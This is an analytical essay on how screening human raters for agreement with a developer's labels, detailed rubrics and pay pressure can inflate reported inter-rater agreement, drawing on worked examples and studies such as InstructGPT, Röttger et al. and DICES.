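Selecting raters for agreement can create some of the agreement that is reported. Suppose a developer labels a set of items itself and admits only candidates who match at least 90% of its labels. Any two admitted raters can together differ from the developer on at most 20% of the items, so they must agree with each other on at least 80%. If the paid work contains similar items and the raters judge them as they did in the test, agreement will be high there too. The admission rule produced part of that agreement, so presenting it as independent evidence that the labels are good is circular.

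How much this matters depends on who failed the test. Agreement rises whether the test removes people who guess or people with a different view, and the agreement figure alone doesn't show which happened.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that projects often manufacture "ground truth" through choices like these. They criticise the way requesters judge people's suitability for labelling work by past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other raters. Their review is thematic, so it is better suited to describing the problem than to measuring it.

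### Two views and one cutoff

A large pool of candidates is split between two views about which replies are safe. A-raters, who make up 60% of the pool, are strict about medical advice and relaxed about crude jokes. B-raters, the other 40%, are the reverse. The developer's staff happen to share the A-raters' view, so the reference labels follow it.

Three items in ten are contested, and on these the two views give opposite labels. On the plain items, everyone matches the reference label 95% of the time. On contested items, A-raters match it 90% of the time and B-raters 10%. Their expected scores on a screening test are

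A-raters: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 93.5%

B-raters: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5%

The developer sets a cutoff of 75% on a test with 70 plain and 30 contested items. Nearly all the A-raters pass, but only about 2% of the B-raters do.

Two A-raters agree on a contested item if both follow the reference label or both depart from it, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Two B-raters also agree 82% of the time, while an A-rater and a B-rater agree 18% of the time. Two people drawn at random from the original pool share a view 52% of the time, so they agree on about 51% of contested items (0.52 × 0.82 + 0.48 × 0.18). The table compares this pool with one without B-raters.

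| | Original pool | A-raters only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on plain items | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Agreement on contested items | 51.3% | 82.0% |
| Agreement on all items | 78.7% | 88.0% |
| Share of labels on contested items that follow view A | 58.0% | 90.0% |

Overall agreement rises from 79% to 88%, though nobody became more careful. Even if everyone in the original pool were careful enough to always give the label their view implies, two random raters would still differ on nearly half the contested items, and overall agreement would be only 86%.

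A developer whose staff held view B would admit the B-raters and report the same 88%, with mostly opposite labels on the contested items. Correcting for chance doesn't solve this, because selection also raises kappa, from 0.57 to 0.76 if raters use the two labels equally often.

The last row of the table probably matters most to anyone who uses the data. View A looks close to a consensus after selection, although four in ten candidates reject it.

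A less precise test does less of this damage. On a 20-item test with six contested items and a pass mark of 15, about 27% of B-raters pass by luck. They make up roughly 15% of admitted raters, and agreement on contested items rises only to about 65%.

The effect depends heavily on the share of contested items in the test. If only one item in 20 were contested, B-raters would score about 91% and pass easily.

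### How projects come to filter for agreement

Dataset builders have a practical reason to want a high agreement figure. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 of them for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*. They report that reviewers may ask for agreement figures and treat a low one as a sign of poor data, even when the builders wanted a range of opinions.

A project can also raise agreement without rejecting any raters. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of work, describes pressure to write guidelines that minimise disagreement and to choose problems on which raters will agree. It says those problems tend to be less socially important.

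Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019), in *DpgMedia2019*, give an unusually open account of using agreement to set a filter. They asked subscribers to Dutch newspapers to rate articles on a five-point scale from non-partisan to extremely partisan, and collected ratings from 3,926 people. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.142, not far above chance. The researchers had no reference labels, so they looked for another sign of reliability. The survey also asked which people or groups an article favoured or opposed, and they used the written answers to score each rater:

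score = (t + 1)² ÷ N

Here *N* is the number of articles the person rated and *t* is the number of usable written answers. The researchers discarded raters whose score fell below a cutoff, which they chose according to the alpha that would remain.

The score doesn't measure agreement, which is a point in its favour. But once Yeh and colleagues had used alpha to choose the cutoff, alpha was no longer an independent check on the result. The effect seems to have been small, since alpha was only 0.180 even after all the filtering, which also removed articles with fewer than three ratings and articles that at least half the raters found impossible to judge. They don't separate the effects of these steps, but they released the raw survey data, so other researchers can try a different cutoff.

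The score may also be flawed because only people who found an article biased were asked whom it favoured. A subscriber who read ten articles carefully, judged them all neutral and therefore wrote nothing would score 0.1, while one who named a target in five of the ten would score 3.6. The filter may therefore have removed some people for thinking that most news is fair, which is a view about what the survey measured.

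Some recent projects use agreement more directly. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, compared each rater's labels with the majority label from seven others. After noticing that several prolific workers were submitting labels without reading the text, the researchers discarded the labels of anyone who matched the majority less than 25% of the time. They later restricted the work to people who had matched it at least half the time over 20 or more labels. Both thresholds are low, and the B-raters in the example would meet them, but a careful dissenter might not if most items were contested.

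*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) examines common-sense judgements about duration. The researchers filtered human responses "to achieve substantial inter-annotator agreement", which they define as an alpha of at least 0.6. Because they filtered to reach that level, reaching it can't count as a discovery about how much people agree. They similarly dropped two of six language models because their kappa was below 0.2. Filtering may do little harm here if people mostly agree about how long things last, but it would be riskier for questions about offence or safety.

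Agreement can depend heavily on who the raters are, even when nobody selects them for agreement. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Five raters worked in different combinations, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches with the same task and guidelines. The paper attributes most of this variation to who was on the team, not to the material. One group of three reached 0.693 on one batch and 0.753 on another. A project that kept only those three could report high agreement, but readers would not know whether they were the most skilled raters or just the most alike.

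Readers often lack the information to check whether selecting raters for agreement created the agreement reported. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often reported how raters were recruited and how much material they labelled, but often left out how raters were trained, how disagreements were settled, and the agreement figure itself.

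### Do these filters remove careless raters or dissenters?

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, found that about a third of the raters in a sentiment dataset, more than 450 people, had very low agreement with the majority label. A strict test based on the majority's answers would have removed most of them.

This would be a good outcome if those people were guessing. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) took two datasets of online posts labelled for sexism and sampled 100 posts from each on which raters had disagreed. An expert then decided whether each minority label was a mistake or a justifiable view, and judged it justifiable in 69% of cases in one dataset and 76% in the other.

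Those percentages come from only two datasets and depend on the expert's idea of a good reason. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to make the same judgements, and it matched the manual ones 87% of the time. However, their prompt invited it to explain why a label was valid, which may have encouraged it to find reasons. In the dataset where the figure was 76%, many disagreements arose because several categories fitted a post and raters could choose only one, which is more a flaw in the task than a clash of values. Still, it would be wrong to treat most of this disagreement as carelessness.

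*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of agreement filters. The researchers needed datasets that kept the labels of known spammers, which most projects throw away. Of the 22 they considered, two were suitable: a set of 350 items that 123 people had labelled for harmful language, and a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. The datasets' creators had identified 19 spammers in the first and 40 in the second, using quality checks that drew on several kinds of information.

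Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by three common measures of reliability, including their average kappa with everyone else, and removed the lowest-ranked. On the harmful-language data, the filters classified raters most accurately when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4%. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than assuming that nobody was a spammer. When a filter removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine raters. The filters also tended to reduce the variety of opinion in the data.

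They failed partly because spammers were less random than the methods assume. Most spammers labeled much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. An agreement filter can keep someone who always picks the most common answer, because that person will agree with others fairly often, and remove a thoughtful person with an unusual opinion.

Removing only 5% of raters would leave most of the spammers in both datasets, since they made up 15% and 19% of the raters. A project that expects a lot of spam therefore needs another way to catch it.

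### What InstructGPT's figures show

The circularity argument predicts that raters who passed a test of agreement with a developer will agree with one another more than similar raters who took no test. In the InstructGPT study by Ouyang and colleagues, however, the screened raters agreed with one another less often than the unscreened held-out raters did, at 72.6% (±1.5 points) versus 77.3% (±1.3 points). The 4.7-point gap is more than twice the combined margin of about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

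This counts against the claim that selecting for agreement always produces more of it, and makes it hard to argue that InstructGPT's 72.6% was high because of the screening test. The held-out raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, so the model had evidently learned more than the particular tastes of the people who trained it.

The result is weaker evidence on whether the test removed a point of view, because both groups came from the same suppliers. If the people available through those suppliers already had similar backgrounds or working habits, the held-out group was also selected, even though OpenAI had not tested it. OpenAI also selected for more than agreement, and people chosen partly for their sensitivity to harm may notice more to disagree about.

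The two groups may also have done different work. All raters used the same labelling interface, but Ouyang and colleagues report that the instructions changed during the project and that priorities were reversed between training and final evaluation. Where they give the agreement figures, they don't say whether both groups judged the same items under the same instructions. Most training comparisons were between outputs from similar models, which can be hard to rank. Held-out raters supplied no training data. If they mostly compared strong models with weak ones, their task was easier, which would tend to raise agreement.

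Contested items were probably rare in the everyday work, too. About 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content, which is a rough guide to how often people's values would lead them to different answers. OpenAI deliberately included sensitive material in its screening test. A developer can therefore screen raters heavily on contested items and then measure their agreement on work that contains few of them.

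In the two-view example, if 7% of the items in the paid work were contested, removing every B-rater would raise overall agreement only from about 88% to 90%. A modest difference in difficulty between the two groups' items could hide or reverse that increase.

The check on preferences has the same weakness. A new model might give the better reply to every plain prompt and the reply that view A favours to every contested one. If 7% of prompts were contested and raters made slips as before, A-raters would prefer the new model about 95% of the time, and the original pool, with its 40% of dissenters, about 92%. A gap of this size would be hard to detect, since OpenAI's finding that raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time had a margin of three points. Ouyang and colleagues say that inputs on which people disagree need more study.

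OpenAI also tested whether its reward models could predict the preferences of raters they had not learned from. The researchers divided their own raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The 2.8-point drop suggests that reward models learn something about particular people, but not much.

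That test covered only raters OpenAI had selected. A developer who ran it on the admitted raters in the two-view example would find almost no loss due to differences of view, because hardly any B-raters would be left to predict badly. Neither of OpenAI's checks included the candidates who had failed its screening test, who are the people the circularity argument is about.

### When the circularity is harmless

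A developer can safely select raters who agree with its own answers if it only wants them to apply its standard. High agreement afterwards is good evidence that they apply it consistently, but it is no evidence that the standard is wise, and the developer shouldn't cite it as such.

Factual tasks are similar if someone has established the right answers independently. When a reference label is based on a laboratory result, for example, candidates who match the label agree with each other because they are right about the result.

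On tasks that call for opinions, a developer can avoid much of the problem by testing candidates only on plain items. In the two-view example, A-raters and B-raters would both score about 95% on such a test, while people guessing between two labels would score about 50%. A 75% cutoff would remove nearly all the guessers without changing the balance of views. The developer would then report 79% agreement instead of 88%, and the lower figure would reflect real disagreement among competent raters.

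*SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating long videos generated from text, used a similar approach. The researchers looked for workers who repeatedly gave clearly inconsistent answers on easy cases, such as those where four out of five other workers had chosen the same option. They also considered other signs, such as very short completion times, and excluded 227 workers after reviewing them by hand.

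But agreement among four of five raters doesn't guarantee that an item is easy. In the original two-view pool, at least four of five randomly chosen raters would give the same label to about 41% of the contested items. A developer that used this rule alone would sometimes count a B-rater's honest answer as an error. Requiring repeated errors and several kinds of evidence, as *SLVMEval* did, makes a wrongful exclusion less likely.

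Filters that don't use labels, such as attention checks, are usually safer still, but the developer has to check that they are unrelated to opinion. In *DpgMedia2019*, people who saw no bias had less to write about, so written comments were not the neutral sign of effort they appeared to be.

Developers use agreement figures to make further decisions, including whether a model judge can replace people, so bias in selecting raters may affect more than the figure itself. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for deciding whether a model can replace people, and simulates a pool of raters split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. The paper treats this as correct behaviour when researchers want the shared view, and recommends other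 versions of the test when they want each group represented.

A developer that had already screened out its B-raters would have no smaller group left to represent. It would probably approve a model judge that followed view A, and could then cite the judge's close match with its human raters as further evidence that both were right.

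## Do raters give their own judgement or the one the rubric asks for?

Raters can do either, and a detailed task rubric can lead people who would otherwise disagree to give nearly the same answers. Suppose a developer admits both the A-raters and the B-raters from the two-view example, but the B-raters work out which labels the developer wants and give those instead of their own. Agreement on the paid work rises from 79% to 88%, just as it would if the developer had rejected all the B-raters, and the labels look the same in both cases.

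Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer asked the raters to do.

### Opinions and policies

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that anyone who collects labels should decide in advance whether to record raters' different beliefs or have raters apply a single one.

Descriptive labelling works much like a survey, where the spread of people's own answers shows how opinion is divided. Röttger and colleagues mention a study of eight countries in which people differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language was, but people everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful. A developer could use such data to find contested items or estimate how many users would object to a reply.

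Prescriptive labelling suits a social media company that wants to train software to enforce its content policy. Software trained on a mixture of raters' opinions would not match anyone's policy.

Under prescriptive labelling, a disagreement between raters means that either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the organisation can try to fix either problem. Under descriptive labelling, the labels alone don't show whether two raters disagree because they hold different opinions, which is the information the organisation wants, or because one of them made a mistake.

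Both kinds of labelling are hard to do well. Descriptive labelling needs many raters per item for its results to represent a population. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 people judge the toxicity of only 15 posts. Prescriptive labelling needs rules for almost every case. The Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

Many projects don't clearly ask raters for either kind of judgement. Röttger and colleagues sorted 11 English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse by how far their creators had encouraged or discouraged personal judgement. Three were clearly descriptive (encouraging it), two were clearly prescriptive (discouraging it), and six fell in between. One of those six gave raters 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but several called for personal judgement, such as whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag.

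### One set of posts, three sets of instructions

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues took 200 Twitter posts from an existing hate speech dataset, choosing only posts on which the three original raters had split two to one. By majority vote, half of the posts were hateful and half were not.

Sixty people in the UK, recruited through Mechanical Turk, were assigned at random to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful, and was paid at least £16 an hour. Only the instructions differed between groups. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of raters, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement when there are more than two raters.

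| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" No guidelines, and a request to ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? A short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines, and a request to set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |

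On average, two raters from the first group would label about 52 of the 200 posts differently, compared with about 13 for two raters given detailed guidelines. The researchers assigned the instructions at random and had not selected raters for agreeing with their views, so this is direct evidence that a task rubric can produce agreement by itself.

The two agreement figures together imply that the first two groups each used their more common label about 80% of the time, and the third group 83%. The detailed guidelines therefore did not work simply by pushing nearly every post into one category.

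Raters who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters giving personal opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views. If so, a developer that gives raters a two-line definition of "harmful" is probably collecting their opinions, even if it says they are applying a standard.

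The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers deliberately picked disputed posts, which left a lot of room for agreement to rise. The third group was also asked to judge objectively, and this request doesn't appear in the printed instructions for the short-definition group, so it may have caused some of the increase. Röttger and colleagues report agreement among the raters, but not how often the labels matched what the people who wrote the guidelines would have chosen.

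The experiment also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The groups were assigned at random, so the people with detailed guidelines probably disagreed with each other privately about these posts about as much as the people who gave their own opinions.

### What raters copy from examples

Task rubrics usually contain examples, which can influence people in unintended ways. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions that included sample questions. For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues identified the most common word pattern in the samples. On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 61% of the questions the workers wrote.

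In some datasets, the pattern was even more common in what workers wrote than in the samples. Quoref, for example, tests whether a reader can tell which person or thing a phrase refers to. About 36% of its sample questions asked "What is the name" or something very similar, compared with about 59% of the questions workers wrote.

Some repetition is natural, since "how long" is an obvious way to ask about the duration of an event. To check this, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with samples and 38% of those written without. For the Quoref task, the share of questions asking for a name was 32% with samples and 8% without. These figures are rough because only ten people took part, but they suggest that samples have a strong effect and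 that a good part of the "how long" pattern would have appeared anyway.

The copying made some models look better than they were. Test and training questions came from the same instructions, so a model that had learned the pattern scored higher on the test. The smaller models averaged 56.4 out of 100 on test questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on those that didn't. For larger models, the gap was only 1.4 points.

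These workers wrote questions rather than judging answers, so the percentages can't be applied directly to raters. The nearest equivalent is probably a rater who learns a rule from the examples that differs from the written one. If a rubric forbids excessive doses, but all its unsafe examples mention a dose and none of its safe ones do, raters might start to mark any reply that mentions a dose as unsafe. They would agree with one another, but the developer would have trained its model on an unintended rule.

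### What raters can lose

Raters also have financial reasons to give the answer they think the requester wants. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of how people label misogynistic tweets, points out that requesters on crowdwork platforms can reject a task and refuse to pay for it. Workers can also lose future jobs because of a rejection. The search for dependable raters described earlier admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 99%, so someone with 1,000 completed tasks could have had at most ten rejected.

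Suppose a developer pays the nurse from the earlier example 20 cents for each label it accepts and nothing for the others. She considers a reply safe, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer wants "unsafe". Answering "safe" would earn her 4 cents on average, and answering "unsafe" would earn her 16 cents. If she cares only about the money, she should give the label she thinks the developer is more likely to accept, whatever her own opinion.

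The threat of removal has a similar effect. If a developer dismisses anyone who matches fewer than 75% of its hidden test items, an honest B-rater in the two-view example risks dismissal, because her expected score is 69.5%. Answering as an A-rater would on just a quarter of the contested items raises her expected score to 75.5%, slightly above the cutoff, and doing so on all of them raises it to 93.5%.

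Paying raters per item also discourages them from studying the rubric. Munir and colleagues put the "invisible tax" of unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, at 33%. Rereading long guidelines also takes time and earns raters nothing extra, so they may earn more by quickly guessing what the requester wants than by reading the rubric carefully.

The pressure is greater for people who depend on the work. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of four countries, found that platform work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelan data workers it covered. They spent most of the money on necessities. Venezuelan workers also run online groups where they help one another find suitable tasks and understand clients' demands. These groups probably improve the work, but they may also inflate agreement between raters, because members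 who have discussed a client's demands no longer label independently.

### Evidence from fieldwork

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images. They argue that earlier research on biased labels paid too much attention to raters' opinions and too little to the people above them. At these companies, those people imposed categories on the raters, and through the raters on the data. Most of those involved took this for granted and often presented it as a technical matter.

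Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, examined work that clients outsource to Venezuela and Argentina. They analysed task instructions, interviewed workers, managers and requesters, and observed work on platforms and at an outsourcing company. They conclude that requesters use instructions to impose their own interpretation of the data, and that poverty and dependence leave workers no choice but to obey.

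In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues cite research on Venezuelan image labellers, some of whose apparent errors arose because an English word and its Spanish translation covered slightly different sets of objects. A worker could choose the right label in Spanish and still be wrong according to the client's English categories.

Munir and colleagues argue in their review of 346 papers that workers who fear they won't be paid put compliance before honest judgement. They use the term "performative alignment" for the way these workers suppress their own cultural knowledge and guess what the requester wants.

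In *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 raters, 10 industry experts and 12 machine learning practitioners in India, and found that the interests, priorities and values of people above the raters dictated their work. Two other studies directly support this conclusion, one by Miceli and Posada and one by Varanasi and others on low-income women who do crowd work.

The evidence for performative alignment therefore comes from three supporting studies, not from all 346 papers in the review. Two of the three share an author with the review, so the review is not a fully independent assessment of them. Munir and colleagues make a related claim that workers have an economic incentive to give quick, generic answers. They cite the research by Varanasi and others again, a study of crowdworkers who describe images, and a paper on whether AI systems that discuss images need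 the conversation history. The last seems an indirect source, at best, for a claim about workers' incentives.

Still, the interviews and fieldwork are good evidence that requesters decide how raters should interpret data and that some raters feel unable to object. Researchers heard similar accounts in several countries, and workers know what they are afraid of losing. The same methods are much weaker for estimating how often fear changes a label, because that would require comparing raters' private opinions with the labels they submitted for a large number of items.

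The effect of poverty is also hard to separate from the effect of instructions. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters earned almost 50% more than the London living wage of the time, and those with detailed guidelines still gave very similar answers. Insecure pay may well increase compliance, but clear instructions can produce a lot of it among decently paid raters. A better test would give everyone the same rubric and randomly vary the penalty for a rejected label. I expect the penalty would matter most where the rubric is vague, because raters have to guess there.

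### Demand characteristics and Campbell's law

In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne used the term demand characteristics for the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what the experimenter expects. He argued that participants often want to help and so behave as they think the experiment requires. They can do this even when there is no penalty for doing otherwise. The students in the study by Parmar and colleagues, for instance, had no obvious financial reason to follow the sample questions.

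Raters can take cues about which judgement is wanted from the wording of a question, the examples in the rubric, the feedback on practice items and the screening test. AlpacaFarm told its raters to use their own preferences, but had selected them because their answers agreed with those of five students. A rater who remembered the test might reasonably have wondered whose preferences to give.

Telling raters the purpose of a task can also change their answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and others in which some raters judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether the same outfit broke a dress code based on that description. Raters were less likely to find that someone had broken the dress code than to find the features that would break it. Fleisig and colleagues think raters were considering what might happen to the wearer.

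In a survey that Fleisig and colleagues cite, more than two thirds of Mechanical Turk workers believed that knowing the purpose of a labelling task would help them. That is a good reason to explain the purpose of a prescriptive task, since it can help raters interpret an unclear rule, but in a descriptive task it may hint at a preferred answer.

Demand characteristics distort descriptive labels because raters may report what they think the developer believes. The opinion prompt used by Röttger and colleagues tried to limit a related problem by telling raters to disregard what other people would think. Under prescriptive labelling, the developer openly asks raters for the judgement it wants, so hidden cues are a problem mainly when they contradict the written rules, or when the rules don't cover a case and raters look for hints.

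Under Campbell's law, the more a decision depends on a measure, the stronger the pressure to distort both the measure and the activity it is meant to track. The law applies to raters when their pay or their place on a project depends on their match rate. They can raise that rate by applying the rubric carefully, but also by learning to recognise hidden test items or by asking colleagues which answers the client accepts.

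The law also applies to managers and researchers. Zhao and colleagues describe reviewers who expect high agreement. That expectation gives researchers a reason to narrow the rubric or drop difficult items, even if they originally wanted to learn what people think.

Röttger and colleagues wanted to see how much their raters would agree. They describe no link between agreement and pay, and the raters had no apparent reason to push the figure up, so Campbell's law is a poor explanation for the 94% agreement in their experiment. The same figure would be harder to interpret on a commercial project that dismisses people for low match rates.

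### When compliance is the job

Raters can reasonably set aside their own judgement and follow the rubric when the task is to apply a policy. For example, a developer has to decide whether its model may give doses of medicine, and it needs labels that reflect that decision consistently. If raters follow their own opinions instead, who labels the examples may determine whether the model learns to answer a question about painkillers.

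If the developer hires the nurse to apply its policy, and she marks a dose "safe" because she thinks the policy is wrong, she has made an error. She may be right about the policy, but the developer will read her label to mean that its rules allow a dose they forbid. If many raters did the same, the model would learn a policy that nobody had written or approved, and the developer would have trouble finding out why. The nurse should apply the rule and report her objection separately.

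Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let other people examine and challenge the chosen belief. The unwritten opinions of a few dozen anonymous contractors are much harder to challenge. But outsiders can only challenge the guidelines if the developer lets them read them, and many developers keep them private.

This defence answers part of the criticism from the fieldwork, because prescriptive labelling requires someone to decide on the categories and raters to accept them for the job. The criticism is stronger when the categories are arbitrary, when the organisation presents a contestable choice as fact, or when workers can't safely point out a mistake. Miceli and Posada recommend making the worldviews in task instructions explicit, and a supporter of prescriptive labelling could easily agree.

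A developer that only wants its policy applied still has reason to protect raters who speak up. Guidelines always have gaps, which raters must fill with their own judgement. Suppose the rule on doses doesn't mention medicines for pets. A rater who feels secure might ask what to do. One who is worried about her pay is more likely to pick the answer she expects the developer to accept. If her colleagues make the same guess, agreement stays high and the developer never discovers the gap.

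Sometimes raters have no good way to raise such problems. One dataset builder interviewed by Zhao and colleagues said that the design of a vendor's platform made it impossible to collect feedback directly from workers. Without that feedback, a developer may mistake raters' silence for agreement with the rubric.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they used for each item, which most projects don't keep track of. A manager could then see whether three people who chose "unsafe" applied the same rule, applied different rules, or found no rule that fitted. The record wouldn't show whether the raters agreed with the policy, but it would help the manager tell whether they followed the rubric or guessed the answer.

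### What a high compliance score shows

Suppose raters match a developer's reference labels on about 94% of hidden test items. If the labelling is prescriptive, this is good evidence that they can apply the rubric to items of that kind. But if the rubric has 20 rules and the hidden items test only five, raters could score 94% and still misapply the other 15. A high score is also no evidence that the raters think the rules are sensible.

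If the labelling is descriptive, contested items have no correct answer for raters to match. A 94% match could mean that the test contains few contested items, that the raters happen to share the developer's views, that the developer admitted only people who share them, or that raters have learned to give the expected answer.

Higher agreement with the reference labels can be a sign of worse data. In the two-view example, the original pool would match the reference labels about 84% of the time if everyone answered honestly, because four in ten raters disagree with the developer on most contested items. If agreement rose to 94% during the project while the items and raters stayed the same, the B-raters would most likely have stopped giving their own opinions.

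## How much do the results depend on the raters' backgrounds and values?

On contested items, raters' values can affect the results a great deal, while demographic characteristics such as race and gender usually explain only a small part of the differences between raters. In one study of racist online posts, a single measure of attitudes accounted for up to a third of the variation in people's ratings, and gender for less than 3%. Small group differences can still affect a trained model, because training draws on many ratings. In an experiment that trained models on different groups' ratings, the results differed by three to five points on a 100-point scale.

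### Attitudes and toxicity ratings

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 online posts. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five were anti-Black, including one that asked why there is no white history month. The researchers wanted people's own perceptions, so they did not impose a definition of toxicity. Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, including what the paper calls racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

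The table shows how strongly some of these characteristics were linked to average offensiveness ratings of the five anti-Black posts. A negative correlation (*r*) means that raters with more of the characteristic tended to give lower ratings, and *r* squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the characteristic accounts for. For gender and race, *d* is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread within a group.

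| Rater characteristic | Link with offensiveness ratings | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender (women rated higher) | d = 0.32 | about 2.5% |
| Race (Black raters rated higher) | d = 0.30 | about 1% |

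These shares overlap, so they can't be added. The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the participants were Black. In a pool with equal numbers of Black and White raters, the same gap would account for about 2%.

Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White participants rated them 3.59. If ratings followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Black rater would have given a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater about 58% of the time. Sap and colleagues also asked how racist the posts were. Those ratings did not differ significantly by race, but their correlation with raters' racist beliefs was even stronger, at −0.57.

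Conservative raters found anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal raters did, but found swearing more offensive. Holding traditional values also correlated with finding swearing more offensive (r = 0.25). A developer therefore can't call one group stricter than another without specifying the type of post.

The researchers then ran a study closer to an ordinary labelling project, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post had six raters: two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants. Raters with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, especially if the posts contained a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed.

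All participants were in the United States, and the first study used only five hand-picked posts of each kind, so its effect sizes could change with other posts. The correlations also don't show that the attitudes caused the ratings. Still, a developer trying to predict how someone would rate these anti-Black posts would learn much more from asking a few questions about hate speech than from knowing the person's race.

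### Safety ratings from a varied pool

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. The researchers had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. For a second set of 990 conversations, they used 173 raters in the United States and India, each of whom saw only part of the set.

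For the smaller set, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. The final pool had 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 13 multiracial and 25 White raters, but nearly half of the 104 were in the youngest age group. A comparison of Black and White raters depends on 48 people. If they judged more conversations, we would know their views more precisely, but they would be no more typical of other Black or White Americans.

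Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within ethnic groups. On a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did. On two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most. Which group appears to agree most can therefore depend on the measure.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used statistical models to predict how people rate the safety of conversations. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Race and ethnicity mattered only in combination with another factor, such as gender or the severity of the harm. Including these combinations in the models showed which groups differed, but the models predicted ratings about as well without them.

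*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent study, found different patterns among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings). The replies came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy.

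Ali and colleagues report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from odds ratios, which can sound larger than the differences in people's answers. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would agree. If half of White participants agreed that a reply showed emotional awareness, about 59% of Black participants would. The gap between liberals and conservatives on emotional awareness was smaller, equivalent to 50% versus 56%.

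The researchers estimated 14 demographic effects for each of the five qualities, and seven of the 70 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about three or four at the usual threshold, but several of the seven were far beyond that threshold, so they are unlikely to all be due to chance. Age had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, although younger raters had been noticeably stricter in the earlier study of chatbot safety.

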